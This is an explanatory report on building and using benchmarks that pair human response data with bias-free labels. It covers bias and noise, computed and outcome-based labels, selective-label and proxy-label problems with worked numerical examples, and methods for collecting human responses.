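# Benchmarks that pair human responses with bias-free labels: how to build them, use them and judge them

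## The two kinds of label and what each is for

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Most benchmarks have a single answer key, which holds either the answers people gave or the correct answers. The difference hardly matters for easy items, but where people go wrong, a system cannot match both their answers and the correct ones.

A dual-label benchmark gives two kinds of label for each item. The first is human response data, the recorded answers of real people (the respondents), kept separately for each person where possible. The second is a bias-free label, the answer the item would get without human bias or error. Benchmark builders determine this label by looking up what happened, calculating the answer, or following an expert procedure. Real bias-free labels only approximate this ideal.

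### From answers to a score

A benchmark works much like a school exam. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, illustrates this with a puzzle that asks for the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. This is the Fibonacci series, so the answer 21 gets an error of 0 and any other answer gets an error of 1. The test score is the average error over all items. A system that misses 20 items in 100 has an average error of 0.2, which most results tables would show as 80% accuracy.

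That number is supposed to represent something broader than the items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the key. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact match for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else.

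Exact matching works the same way whatever kind of label the key contains. The answer to a GSM8K problem is correct because of the arithmetic, regardless of how many people get it wrong. For questions such as whether a remark is ironic or a forum post is supportive, benchmark builders commonly ask several people and enter the majority's answer in the key, which then summarizes human responses but leaves out the minority's. A score of 90% can therefore mean that a system solved nine in ten word problems or that it agreed with most of the annotators on nine in ten forum posts, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

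A majority vote can be a fair estimate of the truth, but it fails when most people make the same mistake. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If enough respondents say 10, an answer key built by majority vote will contain 10, and a system that does the algebra correctly will be marked wrong.

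Ordinary benchmarks do use human answers as a baseline against which to compare a system's score. In the sample that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32.4% of articles made such a comparison. A baseline is typically one figure, such as the share of items that people got right. Human response data are meant to show what that figure can't: which items people missed, whether the same people missed them, and whether the wrong answers erred in the same direction.

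### Normative and descriptive

Psychologists who study judgment have long kept these matters apart, and their vocabulary is useful here too. *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) starts from the field's practical aim, which is to improve judgments or at least keep them from getting worse. That requires a criterion for good judgment, which a normative model supplies. For quantities such as the populations of cities, the normative model is "simply the right answers". For other questions, it is a rule. For example, someone who gives X a 0.6 chance of winning a competition and Y a 0.7 chance has broken the rules of probability, whoever wins.

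A descriptive model is a theory of how people judge and decide. It succeeds when it predicts what they do, whether or not they are right. In a dual-label benchmark, the normative standard (a proof, a probability calculation, a recorded outcome) produces the bias-free label, and a descriptive model has to fit the human responses. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) applies the same two terms to language models and reports a trade-off between building models for people to use and building models to stand in for people.

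Baron says that researchers must justify a normative standard independently of what they observe people doing. If they assumed that people are rational and inferred the right answers from people's behaviour, they would conclude that people are rational and that nothing needs improving. An answer key built by majority vote has this defect, because it can never show that the majority was mistaken.

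### Bias and noise

A departure is any human response that differs from the bias-free label. Departures can reflect bias or noise, and often both. Bias is error that leans the same way across people or items, while noise is scatter in the answers to the same item. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of that error. His co-author Olivier Sibony gives the example of a household guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take. Everyone is too optimistic, which is bias, and their guesses differ, which is noise.

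Some made-up numbers show how the two add up. Say the renovation takes 12 weeks, and three people had forecast 6, 8 and 10. Their errors are −6, −4 and −2 weeks, so the bias is the average, −4. The forecasts also scatter around their own mean of 8, and the average squared distance from that mean is about 2.7. Square the bias to get 16, add 2.7, and the result is 18.7, which is exactly the average of the three squared errors. For numerical judgments this always holds:

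mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

The variance is the noise term. If a hundred more people of the same kind make forecasts, the scatter cancels and the average settles close to 8 weeks, which is still four weeks short. Averaging over people removes noise but not bias, so adding respondents, however many, does not produce a bias-free label.

A researcher can detect noise by comparing several answers to the same question, but detecting bias also requires a bias-free label. Sibony describes an investment firm that gave its analysts identical financial data on one company and asked each for a valuation. Any two valuations differed by 44% on average, so the firm could see the noise without knowing what the company was really worth. It could not detect bias this way, because all the valuations might have been too high.

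Differences between people's answers are not always errors. Sibony defines noise as *unwanted* variability and gives the example of two doctors who diagnose the same patient differently, so at least one must be wrong. But two people can disagree about a film without either being wrong. Questions of taste, and some moral questions, may have no bias-free label, and a benchmark that includes one anyway presents someone's opinion as fact.

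### The case for supplying both

This report's subject comes from a recommendation by Lance Ying and colleagues that benchmark creators supply both human response data and bias-free labels whenever feasible, and let users choose between them according to purpose. They made the recommendation in the first version of a position paper, posted in February 2025, on how to test whether AI systems are human-like. Most of the paper, including a re-annotation of nine existing benchmarks, argues that benchmark builders should gather more and richer human answers. The recommendation appears in Section 5.2, which responds to the worry that human answers contain biases and errors.

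Someone training or testing a decision system needs the bias-free label. A system trained on past human decisions learns people's mistakes along with their skill, and a test that scores it against human decisions penalises it each time it corrects a mistake.

Someone modelling people needs the human response data. A model meant to forecast how customers will read a price or how voters will answer a question should answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem about as often as people do, rather than always giving the correct answer of 5 cents.

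Using AI to help people decide requires both kinds of label. To step in at the right moments, an assistant needs the correct answer, which the bias-free label provides, and some estimate of where the person is likely to miss it, which can be drawn from human response data. Baron calls designs for improving decisions prescriptive models. An example is making a diversified portfolio the default retirement plan, because people tend to stay with defaults. He warns against designing such remedies without some clarity about both the right answer and what people actually do, and cites programmes that trained divergent thinking to boost creativity, although the evidence indicated that a lack of divergent thinking was not a common problem.

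Choosing by purpose is ordinary good practice in evaluation. On its page about the draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, groups defining the objective and selecting the benchmark as the first stage, and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. When a benchmark has two labels, choosing the label becomes part of that stage.

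Another reason to keep both kinds of label is that a system can be free of typical human errors and still be wrong. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 responses from Jev, a model designed for fast, structured decisions. Jev generally avoided the choice patterns that mark several well-known human biases, but irrelevant numbers and the order of the options shifted its judgments. It also answered a famous probability problem correctly every time, but broke the same probability rule every time in an adapted version. Checking only for human-style bias would have missed some of these errors, as would checking only for correct answers on the famous version.

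The main text of the revised paper drops the sentence recommending both labels. It still says there is no clear answer to whether AI systems should reproduce human cognitive limitations. It holds that harmful racial and gender prejudices should be excluded, but that other biases can be useful in making decisions and are necessary for modelling human behaviour accurately. It leaves open which applications would benefit from human-like cognition.

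The revised discussion gives no argument against supplying both labels, so the change seems more to leave the question open than to reverse the proposal. The proposal therefore has to be judged on its merits. The qualifier "whenever feasible" in the original also mattered, since collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, and for many items a trustworthy bias-free label is even harder to get.

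### Human-like and human-level

Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which perform as well as people do, from human-like systems, which answer the way people do, with similar judgments, uncertainty, mistakes and spread across individuals. Testing whether a system is human-level requires a bias-free label and a human baseline, while testing whether it is human-like requires the human responses themselves.

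Human-likeness is not useful in many applications. The revised paper gives protein structure prediction and weather forecasting as examples, and acknowledges that tests at the frontier of human expertise, such as research mathematics, may also call for other criteria. It focuses on systems that reason, interact and collaborate with people.

Words for abilities cause confusion because they come from human life. Freiesleben points out that when people hear that a model has scored well on "reasoning", they tend to understand the word as they would for a person and infer related abilities that nobody tested. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to this habit in *Position* and want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, describes an article in *Science* that moves away from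 asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human.

These objections count against treating a benchmark score as proof of a human trait, even when the benchmark has both kinds of label. A system whose answers match people's may have reached them in a different way. But the objections don't apply to practical uses such as predicting what people will choose, which requires a record of their past choices.

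### A running example

Suppose a school system has 1,000 students, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, and 300 students in each group go on to pass their final exam. Before the exam, human judges use each student's file to predict whether the student will pass. The exam result is the bias-free label, and the prediction is the human response. The setting resembles that of the real SchoolPerformance dataset, but the numbers are made up.

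| Group | Exam result | Students | Judges predict pass | Judges predict fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| A | Fail | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| B | Pass | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| B | Fail | 200 | 40 | 160 |

The judges correctly predict whether a student passes or fails 780 times in 1,000 (270 + 140 + 210 + 160). The other 220 predictions are departures.

A system that also got 780 students right would be human-level on this benchmark, even if it misjudged entirely different students. To be human-like, it would have to make the same mistakes as the judges, predicting a pass for about 270 of A's passing students but only about 210 of B's. Which system scores better depends on the answer key. If the key is the judges' predictions, a system that predicted every exam result correctly would score 78%, and a system that copied the judges would score 100%.

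## Choosing and producing the bias-free label

Before producing any labels, a benchmark builder has to decide what would make an answer right. This is easy when the answer can be calculated, like the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem, or looked up, like whether a defendant appeared in court. It is harder for items where neither is possible.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw this line in the revised version of *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, the position paper that first proposed supplying both labels. They distinguish tasks with a normative standard of correctness, such as proving theorems, from subjective tasks without one, such as judging moral permissibility or humour. For subjective tasks, they call scoring against one fixed label "fundamentally misguided" and recommend comparing a system with the full spread of human answers. When they put existing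 benchmark items to new participants, the answers matched the published key on 72% of trials about moral permissibility and 73% about dark humour. Unlike mismatches on an arithmetic test, the remaining quarter or so may not be mistakes, because the key to a moral question may reflect only one of several defensible views.

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a standard is missing. Ying and colleagues mention The Dress, a photograph whose colours people saw in sharply different ways although the real dress had a measurable colour. A better test is whether anything other than opinion could show that an answer is wrong.

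The wording of the question often decides whether a bias-free label exists. The dark humour task asks whether a text was *intended* to be funny, which is a fact about the writer, so a builder could get a usable label by asking writers to record their intentions. "Is this joke funny?" has no such label. Similarly, a builder could replace "Is this act permissible?", which has no agreed key, with "Does this act break the archive's rules?", which has one. Rewording changes what the benchmark measures, though. A system that applies an archive's rules correctly has not demonstrated moral judgment. If no rewording serves the purpose, the builder should publish the human responses alone.

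### The dispute over what counts as a bias

Even when a question has a right answer, psychologists disagree about which standard determines it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments founded the modern study of cognitive biases, judged people's responses by probability theory, logic and consistency of choice. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, give the example of preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so the preference is an error however good or bad the treatment is. Such standards appeal to benchmark builders because they require no facts about the world.

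Gerd Gigerenzer objects that such rules suit problems in which people know all the options and probabilities, which they don't in most real decisions. Under his alternative, ecological rationality, a way of deciding is good if it works well in the environment where people use it, even if it ignores information. His article *Psychological AI* applies this idea to predicting whether defendants will appear in court. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, uses more than 130 variables, yet it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Gigerenzer describes a method that selects variables, fits a regression and then rounds the weights. Rounding loses precision but can improve prediction, because very precise weights partly reflect chance patterns in the old data.

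Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose a third standard, resource rationality, which is the best use a mind can make of limited time and computing power. A person who stops thinking once further thought would take more time and effort than it is worth has made no error by this standard, even if the answer is slightly wrong.

This made-up problem shows how much the choice of label matters. A school had 10, 10, 10, 10 and 30 pupils absent with flu in the last five weeks. How many will be absent next week?

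If the item tells respondents to assume that the weeks are independent and that the underlying average does not change, the standard statistical estimate is the average of the five weeks, 14. Someone who answers 30 has given far too much weight to the latest figure.

But flu comes in waves, so last week's figure may predict better than a five-week average. If records from past seasons show that it does, the bias-free label under ecological rationality is 30, and an answer of 14 counts as a departure from it.

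For resource rationality, suppose a respondent starts at 30 and adjusts towards 14. Each step halves the remaining distance and takes effort that counts as much as an error of three pupils. The sum of error and effort is 16 with no steps, 8 + 3 = 11 with one, 4 + 6 = 10 with two, and 2 + 9 = 11 with three. Two steps give the lowest sum, so the label is 14 + 4 = 18.

This disagreement is partly about facts. A statistician could build flu waves into the probability model and also get close to 30, but Gigerenzer argues that nobody can be sure of the right model in advance. The dispute therefore matters a great deal for items about the real world, where a recorded outcome is usually a safer label than a calculation, but little for items that state all their assumptions, like the bat-and-ball problem.

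The resource-rational label also depends on who is answering. It is useful for judging whether someone thought well in the ten seconds available, but poor for training a decision system, which doesn't share that person's limits and would learn to answer 18 when it could have answered 14. The penalty for effort also needs independent evidence. If researchers choose whatever penalty best fits people's answers, they can no longer use the standard to show that people are wrong, a circularity Baron warns against. Builders should publish the norm alongside the label, so that users who hold a different norm know which one the label follows.

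### Recorded outcomes

A builder who uses an outcome as the label defines the event and the date, fixes what respondents may see beforehand, and looks up what happened. Exam results and loan repayments are typical outcomes. If an organisation already keeps the records, each label takes little work, and the builder mainly has to wait for the event and match records to items.

A single outcome partly reflects luck. Suppose a court considers a 10% risk of non-appearance acceptable and releases 100 defendants who each have exactly that risk. About ten will fail to appear, but releasing them was no more mistaken than releasing the other 90. Outcomes are therefore better for testing forecasts over many items than for judging whether one decision was sound. Outcomes fail more seriously as labels when some are missing or when the record measures the wrong thing.

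### Answers computed from a specification

A builder can avoid waiting, and luck, by creating the world in which the question arises. Zhang (2026), in *NormWorlds-CF*, does this for questions about what rules permit. Each item starts as a small formal world

w = (F, R, P, q)

where F is a set of facts, R a set of rules, P a list of which rules override which, and q the question. A program called a solver works out the answer. It derives what follows from the facts, finds the rules whose conditions hold, identifies conflicts between them, and applies the priorities. Only then does a template turn the world into text for the test.

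In Zhang's toy example, Alice is an apprentice carrying out an emergency rescue. One rule forbids apprentices to enter an archive, another permits entry for emergency rescues, and the rescue rule has priority. Small edits to this world produce new items whose labels the solver can compute immediately.

| Change to the archive world | Computed answer |
|---|---|
| None | Permitted |
| Remove the priority between the rules | Unresolved conflict |
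| Remove the emergency | Forbidden |
| Add an irrelevant fact | Permitted, for the same reasons |

NormWorlds-CF has 270 families of this kind. Each pairs an original world with four variants, which gives 1,080 pairs. The solver also produces a certificate for every world that lists the decisive rule, the defeated rules and the minimum support for the answer.

The certificates matter because there are only a few possible verdicts, so a test-taker can often reach the right one for a bad reason. When Zhang trained a small language model on final answers alone, it got every verdict right but scored zero on certificates explaining why a proposed wrong answer fails. Adding those certificates to the training raised that score to 0.95. NormWorlds-CF has no human response data, but a builder who added some could ask respondents for the decisive rule as well as the verdict, to distinguish understanding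 from lucky guesses.

Most of the work is in writing the rules and the solver, and producing more labels after that takes almost no effort. The same approach works for games, where the label can be the move a computed optimal player would make.

Computed labels typically fail when the specification doesn't match the world. They are correct relative to the rules, so if the archive's rules are unfair, the labels are too. Zhang describes NormWorlds-CF as a laboratory, not a substitute for open-ended legal expertise. Human respondents add another risk because they read sentences, while the solver works from symbols. If a sentence has a second reasonable meaning, a respondent who seems biased may have answered a different question from the one the solver answered.

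### Matched items with and without a cue

Builders can sometimes detect bias without knowing the right answer. They write two versions of an item that differ only in something that should not affect the answer, then compare the responses.

Itzhak and colleagues use this method to test language models for anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgment. The control version asks how much the respondent would allocate to some purpose. The treatment version first asks whether they intend to allocate more than 74%. Nobody knows the correct allocation, but mentioning 74% should not change it, so the bias-free label is a difference of zero between the average answers. If the control answers averaged 50% and the treatment answers 62%, the measured effect would be 12 points.

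Itzhak and colleagues rescale such gaps to a range of −1 to 1, where a positive score means a shift in the direction the bias predicts. These shifts can go in either direction. On the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure things, the fine-tuned T5 model scored 0.17 and the fine-tuned OLMo model scored −0.13.

The method is easy to scale. Most of the biases in the study come from an existing benchmark with 200 scenarios for each of 30 biases and five variations of each scenario, or 30,000 test cases. Scaling is harder with people, because someone who sees both versions may notice the trick and make the answers match. Builders therefore need separate groups of respondents, large enough to distinguish the difference between their averages from random variation.

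Matched items cannot detect an error that is the same in both versions. If everyone allocates 20 points too much with or without the anchor, the difference between the versions is still zero. The cue may also carry real information. If the person who mentions 74% knows the budget, moving towards 74% is sensible.

Changing one word can also be too weak a test for bias. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss this in a 2020 *Nature* comment, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A researcher might give health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in the patient's name, with each name associated with a different ethnic group. Identical recommendations would rule out the name as a source of bias. But few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name, so experiments like this can underestimate discrimination.

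### Expert panels

If nobody can compute the answer or wait for an outcome, builders can ask experts. In a careful procedure, several experts judge each item independently, following a written protocol and using more information than the respondents had, and then discuss their disagreements. Each added item takes up more of several experts' time.

A panel's label is still a human response, so voting doesn't remove a bias that the experts share. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also cites evidence that human raters' labels can vary substantially with the rater's identity, the context and the details of the protocol. A builder should therefore have a second panel relabel some items. If the two panels often disagree, the label is too unstable to count as bias-free. If they agree, they may still share a bias, so extra information matters more than extra experts. For example,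 pathologists with a tissue sample can correct a mistake that radiologists made from a scan alone, while more radiologists with the same scan might repeat it.

The question put to the panel also has to match the purpose of the labels. *Judging facts, judging norms* criticises the assumption that factual labels are suitable for training a model that will judge people. Experts might all agree that a forum post contains an insult but think it doesn't break the rule against abuse, because the two users are friends joking. A system trained on the factual label would remove the post.

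### Labels for a world without discrimination

Some recorded outcomes are accurate but still reflect human bias. Kusner and Loftus give the example of loan repayment. Employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to earn money and repay loans, so discrimination helps cause some of the defaults on record.

One way to produce a bias-free label is to estimate what the outcome would have been without discrimination. In *CausalFairML via RPID*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2025) define a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected attributes such as gender have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. Their method, set out in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023), moves each person into that world while keeping the person's rank.

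The method starts with a causal diagram of how gender affects the other variables and the outcome. It then finds each woman's rank among comparable women and gives her the value that a man has at the same rank among comparable men. Suppose five women earn 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 thousand, and five comparable men earn 26, 32, 40, 46 and 60 thousand. The woman who earns 30 thousand is in the middle of her group, so her income in the fictitious world is 40 thousand. The method makes the same kind of adjustment to the other quantities that depend on gender.

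The calculation is easy once researchers have a causal diagram, but they can't get the diagram from the data alone. Kusner and Loftus explain that many different causal models could have produced the same dataset, so researchers must also use experiments, expert knowledge and explicit assumptions. The rank-preserving method assumes that its diagrams are correct for both the real world and the fictitious one. No data could identify what would have happened to a particular person, so the method keeps everyone's rank as a substitute.

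Labels that describe a world without discrimination can't be checked against events, because that world never existed. They also suit fewer purposes than other labels. A regulator could use them to estimate how much of a gap in lending is due to discrimination, but a lender that wants to know how many of next year's loans will default needs labels from the actual world.

### When past decisions hide the outcome

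For bail decisions, the obvious label is whether the defendant returned to court, but a court observes this only for defendants whom a judge released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the general problem that people's own decisions determine which cases have recorded outcomes, and that those cases are not a random sample.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical court files. The judge can also see whether any family members came to the hearing, which the files don't record. The numbers are invented.

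| | Defendants | Would fail to appear if released | Judge's decision | Outcome recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family in court | 600 | 60 | Release | Yes |
| No family in court | 400 | 200 | Detain | No |

Of the 600 released defendants, 60 fail to appear, or 10%. If the judge had released everyone, 260 of the 1,000 defendants would have failed to appear, or 26%. A system trained on the recorded outcomes would predict a 10% risk for people with this kind of file. Another 10,000 cases from the same judge would not help, because they would give 10% again.

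The missing labels also distort the assessment of the judge. Of the 400 people detained, 200 would have returned to court. Their detentions are departures, but the benchmark has no outcomes that would identify them. It does record the 60 released defendants who failed to appear. Comparing the judge's decisions with the available labels would therefore reveal all 60 cases of excessive leniency but none of the 200 cases of excessive caution.

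Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a way round this called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Say a court assigns cases at random, so that two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 112 fail to appear. The researcher has the algorithm pick the 200 people it considers riskiest among the 900 the lenient judge released, as if to detain them too. If 90 of those 200 failed to appear, the remaining 700 include 90 failures, compared with the strict judge's 112. The algorithm did better at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

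Contraction can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. A judge who released nearly everyone would solve this problem, since random assignment would make that judge's failure rate close to the rate for all defendants. Courts rarely have such a judge, so researchers extrapolate from the judges they do have. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also drew on differences between bail judges in New York City when they compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, found that correcting for the missing outcomes made predictions more accurate in the same city.

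These methods assume that leniency is a single scale, which may be false. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* constructs an example with three judges who decide whether people were negligent. The judge who finds the most people liable (59%) wrongly condemns only 20 of the 400 who had been careful, while the judge who finds the fewest liable (51%) wrongly condemns 180. The seemingly lenient judge is worse at telling careful people from negligent ones. When judges differ in this way, comparing their overall rates can mislead, even if cases are randomly assigned.

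Another approach fills the gaps with expert decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), as Guerdan and colleagues summarise it, uses the experts' decision as the label where experts decide consistently and the observed outcome elsewhere. This is reasonable if experts agree because the answer is clear, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the labels will contain that prejudice.

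Sometimes the outcomes become available later. People denied parole eventually finish their sentences, and researchers can check predictions against what they do after release. A builder can also obtain missing outcomes directly, for example by having a lender approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject. Lenders can afford this for small loans, but doing the same for bail would mean releasing people whom judges consider dangerous.

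The problem is common wherever people act as gatekeepers, and researchers are still working on it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new estimation methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested in a criminal justice setting. He notes that the core difficulty is that evaluation data come from the decision system researchers want to improve.

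### When the label records the wrong thing

Guerdan and colleagues use the term target variable bias for any systematic difference between the outcome that decision-makers care about, written Y*, and the proxy label in the data, written Y. For example, a court cares about reoffending but has records of rearrest, and an employer cares about job performance but has managers' reviews. Selective labels are one source of the difference, and their framework lists four others.

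Outcome measurement error means the proxy is systematically off, as when police make more arrests in one neighbourhood because they watch it more closely. Intervention effects arise when the decision changes the outcome. For example, a student whom teachers expect to fail gets tutoring and passes, so the recorded pass hides the risk the school wanted to know about. Selection bias arises when features of the cases influenced past decisions, so some groups appear too rarely among the recorded outcomes. Confounding arises when something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome, as the family members did in the bail example.

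Only measurement error affects every kind of task. The other problems arise only when a decision affects the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it. Estimating the nutritional content of a meal doesn't alter the meal, so a benchmark made of such items avoids most of these problems. Guerdan and colleagues observe that laboratory studies often use tasks like this, while real systems often inform decisions that change what happens next. A builder who chooses a task like meal estimation gets better labels but weaker evidence about those decisions.

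A well-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals use commercial risk scores to find patients for care management programmes, which provide extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used score with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

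The programme was meant for people with great health needs, but the algorithm's developers had trained it to predict medical costs. Judged by cost, it looked fair. If R is the risk score and Y the outcome, the test is whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

that is, whether Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. For cost, they nearly did. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995.

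The same score failed the test when health was the outcome. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The score failed because hospitals and insurers spent on average $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Better cost predictions would not have helped, because the gap was in the costs themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap, including transport, demands from work and child care, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system. They estimate that removing the disparity in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

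A count of diagnoses is a proxy too, since patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. The researchers therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

They then trained three new algorithms in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each algorithm's risk score.

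| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the high-risk group nearly doubled from one label to another. Each algorithm predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so any of the labels might have seemed acceptable on predictive accuracy alone.

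The choice of label also changes how good the human decisions look. The patients enrolled in the programme made up 1.3% of the sample and accounted for 2.9% of all costs and 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. If the algorithm had filled the same number of places with the patients of highest predicted cost, they would have accounted for 10.0% of costs and 4.7% of conditions. The human selection therefore looks less than a third as good as the algorithm's when judged by cost, but about 70% as good when judged by health. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so neither figure measures doctors' judgment alone, but a study of human error that used the cost label would have greatly exaggerated the errors.

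The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same predictors and training process.

### Checking how far a label falls short

Accuracy on held-out data, the usual test of a prediction, can't validate a proxy label, because the held-out cases are labeled with the same proxy. Guerdan and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

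The easiest to run is a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which needs no data. The builder imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. For the health algorithm, a perfect forecast of costs would still rank many sick Black patients too low. Any concern that remains is about the label, and it is better to find it before paying for thousands of responses.

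If several records bear on the same goal, a builder can train a model on one and test it on the others, which Guerdan and colleagues call "outcome cross-validation". A child welfare agency, for instance, might have records of confirmed abuse, new referrals, foster placements and hospital visits. If a model trained on one of these also predicts the others well, that is evidence that the chosen label reflects something broader than the one outcome it records. The builder has to run the check separately for each group, because in the health case the cost label performed respectably overall and only a comparison by race exposed its bias.

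Builders can also plant known kinds of errors in clean data and see whether their correction method removes them. But real labels may be wrong in ways the builders didn't think of, and researchers often design the planted errors to match the problem their method solves, so a good result can inspire too much confidence.

Sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the label would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the school example, the judges predicted a pass for 90% of group A's passing students but only 70% of group B's (210 of 300). Some of B's recorded passes may be false, in which case the judges could have been right to predict a fail. To close the gap, 67 of the 300 passes would have to be false, and the judges would have to have predicted a fail for all 67. That would leave 210 correct predictions among 233 true passes, or 90%. Marking errors can't explain the gap if only one student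 in fifty is misgraded, but cheating could if the school suspects that a quarter of group B's passing students cheated.

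## Collecting human responses that can be compared with the bias-free label

A human answer counts as a departure from the bias-free label only if the person was answering the same question the label was made for. Answers can also differ from the label because people have less information than the label is based on, read the question differently or click at random, and in the data these answers look just like bias. A builder has to guard against these other explanations while collecting the responses, because ruling them out afterwards is much harder.

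### Putting the same question to people

Who should answer depends on whose judgment the benchmark is about. In the school example, a benchmark for improving teachers' predictions needs teachers as respondents, since other people may make different mistakes. For a benchmark of workplace dilemmas, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, recruited crowdworkers aged 23 or older with work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. They warn that these workers may still judge differently from finance experts or senior managers who face real consequences. Researchers should also record where they recruited respondents, because people sometimes choose differently online than in a laboratory.

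Respondents need the information that the label presupposes. This means every fact and rule in the calculation for a computed label, and what someone could have known beforehand for a recorded outcome. Ying and colleagues found an item that fails this requirement when they gave existing benchmarks to new participants. Respondents had to judge whether the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was supportive. The benchmark's label is "unsupportive", but most participants, who saw the sentence without its context, leaned towards "supportive". The surrounding conversation may well justify the label, but participants could not have inferred that from the sentence alone.

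If the benchmark will also test AI systems, the systems should get the same instructions as the people. In GAIN, the wording was identical and only the answer format differed. People clicked buttons, while models wrote structured text.

A bias-free label makes it possible to pay respondents for accuracy, which gives them a reason to think. The payment rule should make honest answers earn the most on average. One such rule pays $1 minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the result. If a teacher believes a student has a 70% chance of passing, and a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, she can expect to earn 79 cents by stating 0.7 but only 70 cents by stating 1. Payment also gives people a reason to look the answer up or ask a chatbot, so builders should use unpublished items or supervise the session. For questions without a bias-free label, paying people to match the majority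 would be a mistake, because they would report what they expect others to say.

Attention checks catch people who aren't reading. Kawarada and colleagues mixed the real scenarios with dummy ones that told workers which action to select, and discarded the responses of anyone who failed. This works because following the instruction takes no judgment. A builder who used the bat-and-ball problem as an attention check would exclude the people who answer 10 cents, and so remove the bias the benchmark was meant to record. For the same reason, builders should fix the rule for excluding people before anyone compares their answers with the label.

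### Graded answers, confidence and individual records

A multiple-choice answer doesn't show how strongly a person holds it, so Ying and colleagues recommend graded answers, such as a position on a slider. In one of their items, Jan searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the question is why she did it. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". Only the second is correct according to the answer key, but most participants rated all three as highly likely. If they had been forced to choose one, they would have appeared to disagree with each other.

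A separate question is needed to measure confidence, because a rating of 50 on a scale from "not supportive" to "supportive" could come from someone who is sure that the remark is neutral or from someone who has no idea. Counting how many people choose each option doesn't measure confidence either. Ying and colleagues illustrate this with The Dress, a photograph for which the averaged answers suggest great uncertainty about the colours, though each person was quite sure.

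The builder should store each answer with a code for the person who gave it, instead of keeping only the majority vote. If 70% of respondents get each of two items right, the same 30% may have failed both, or different people may have failed each one. The percentages and the majority vote are the same in both cases, but the first pattern suggests that some people lack a skill, and the second that everyone makes occasional mistakes.

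### Nine benchmarks put to new respondents

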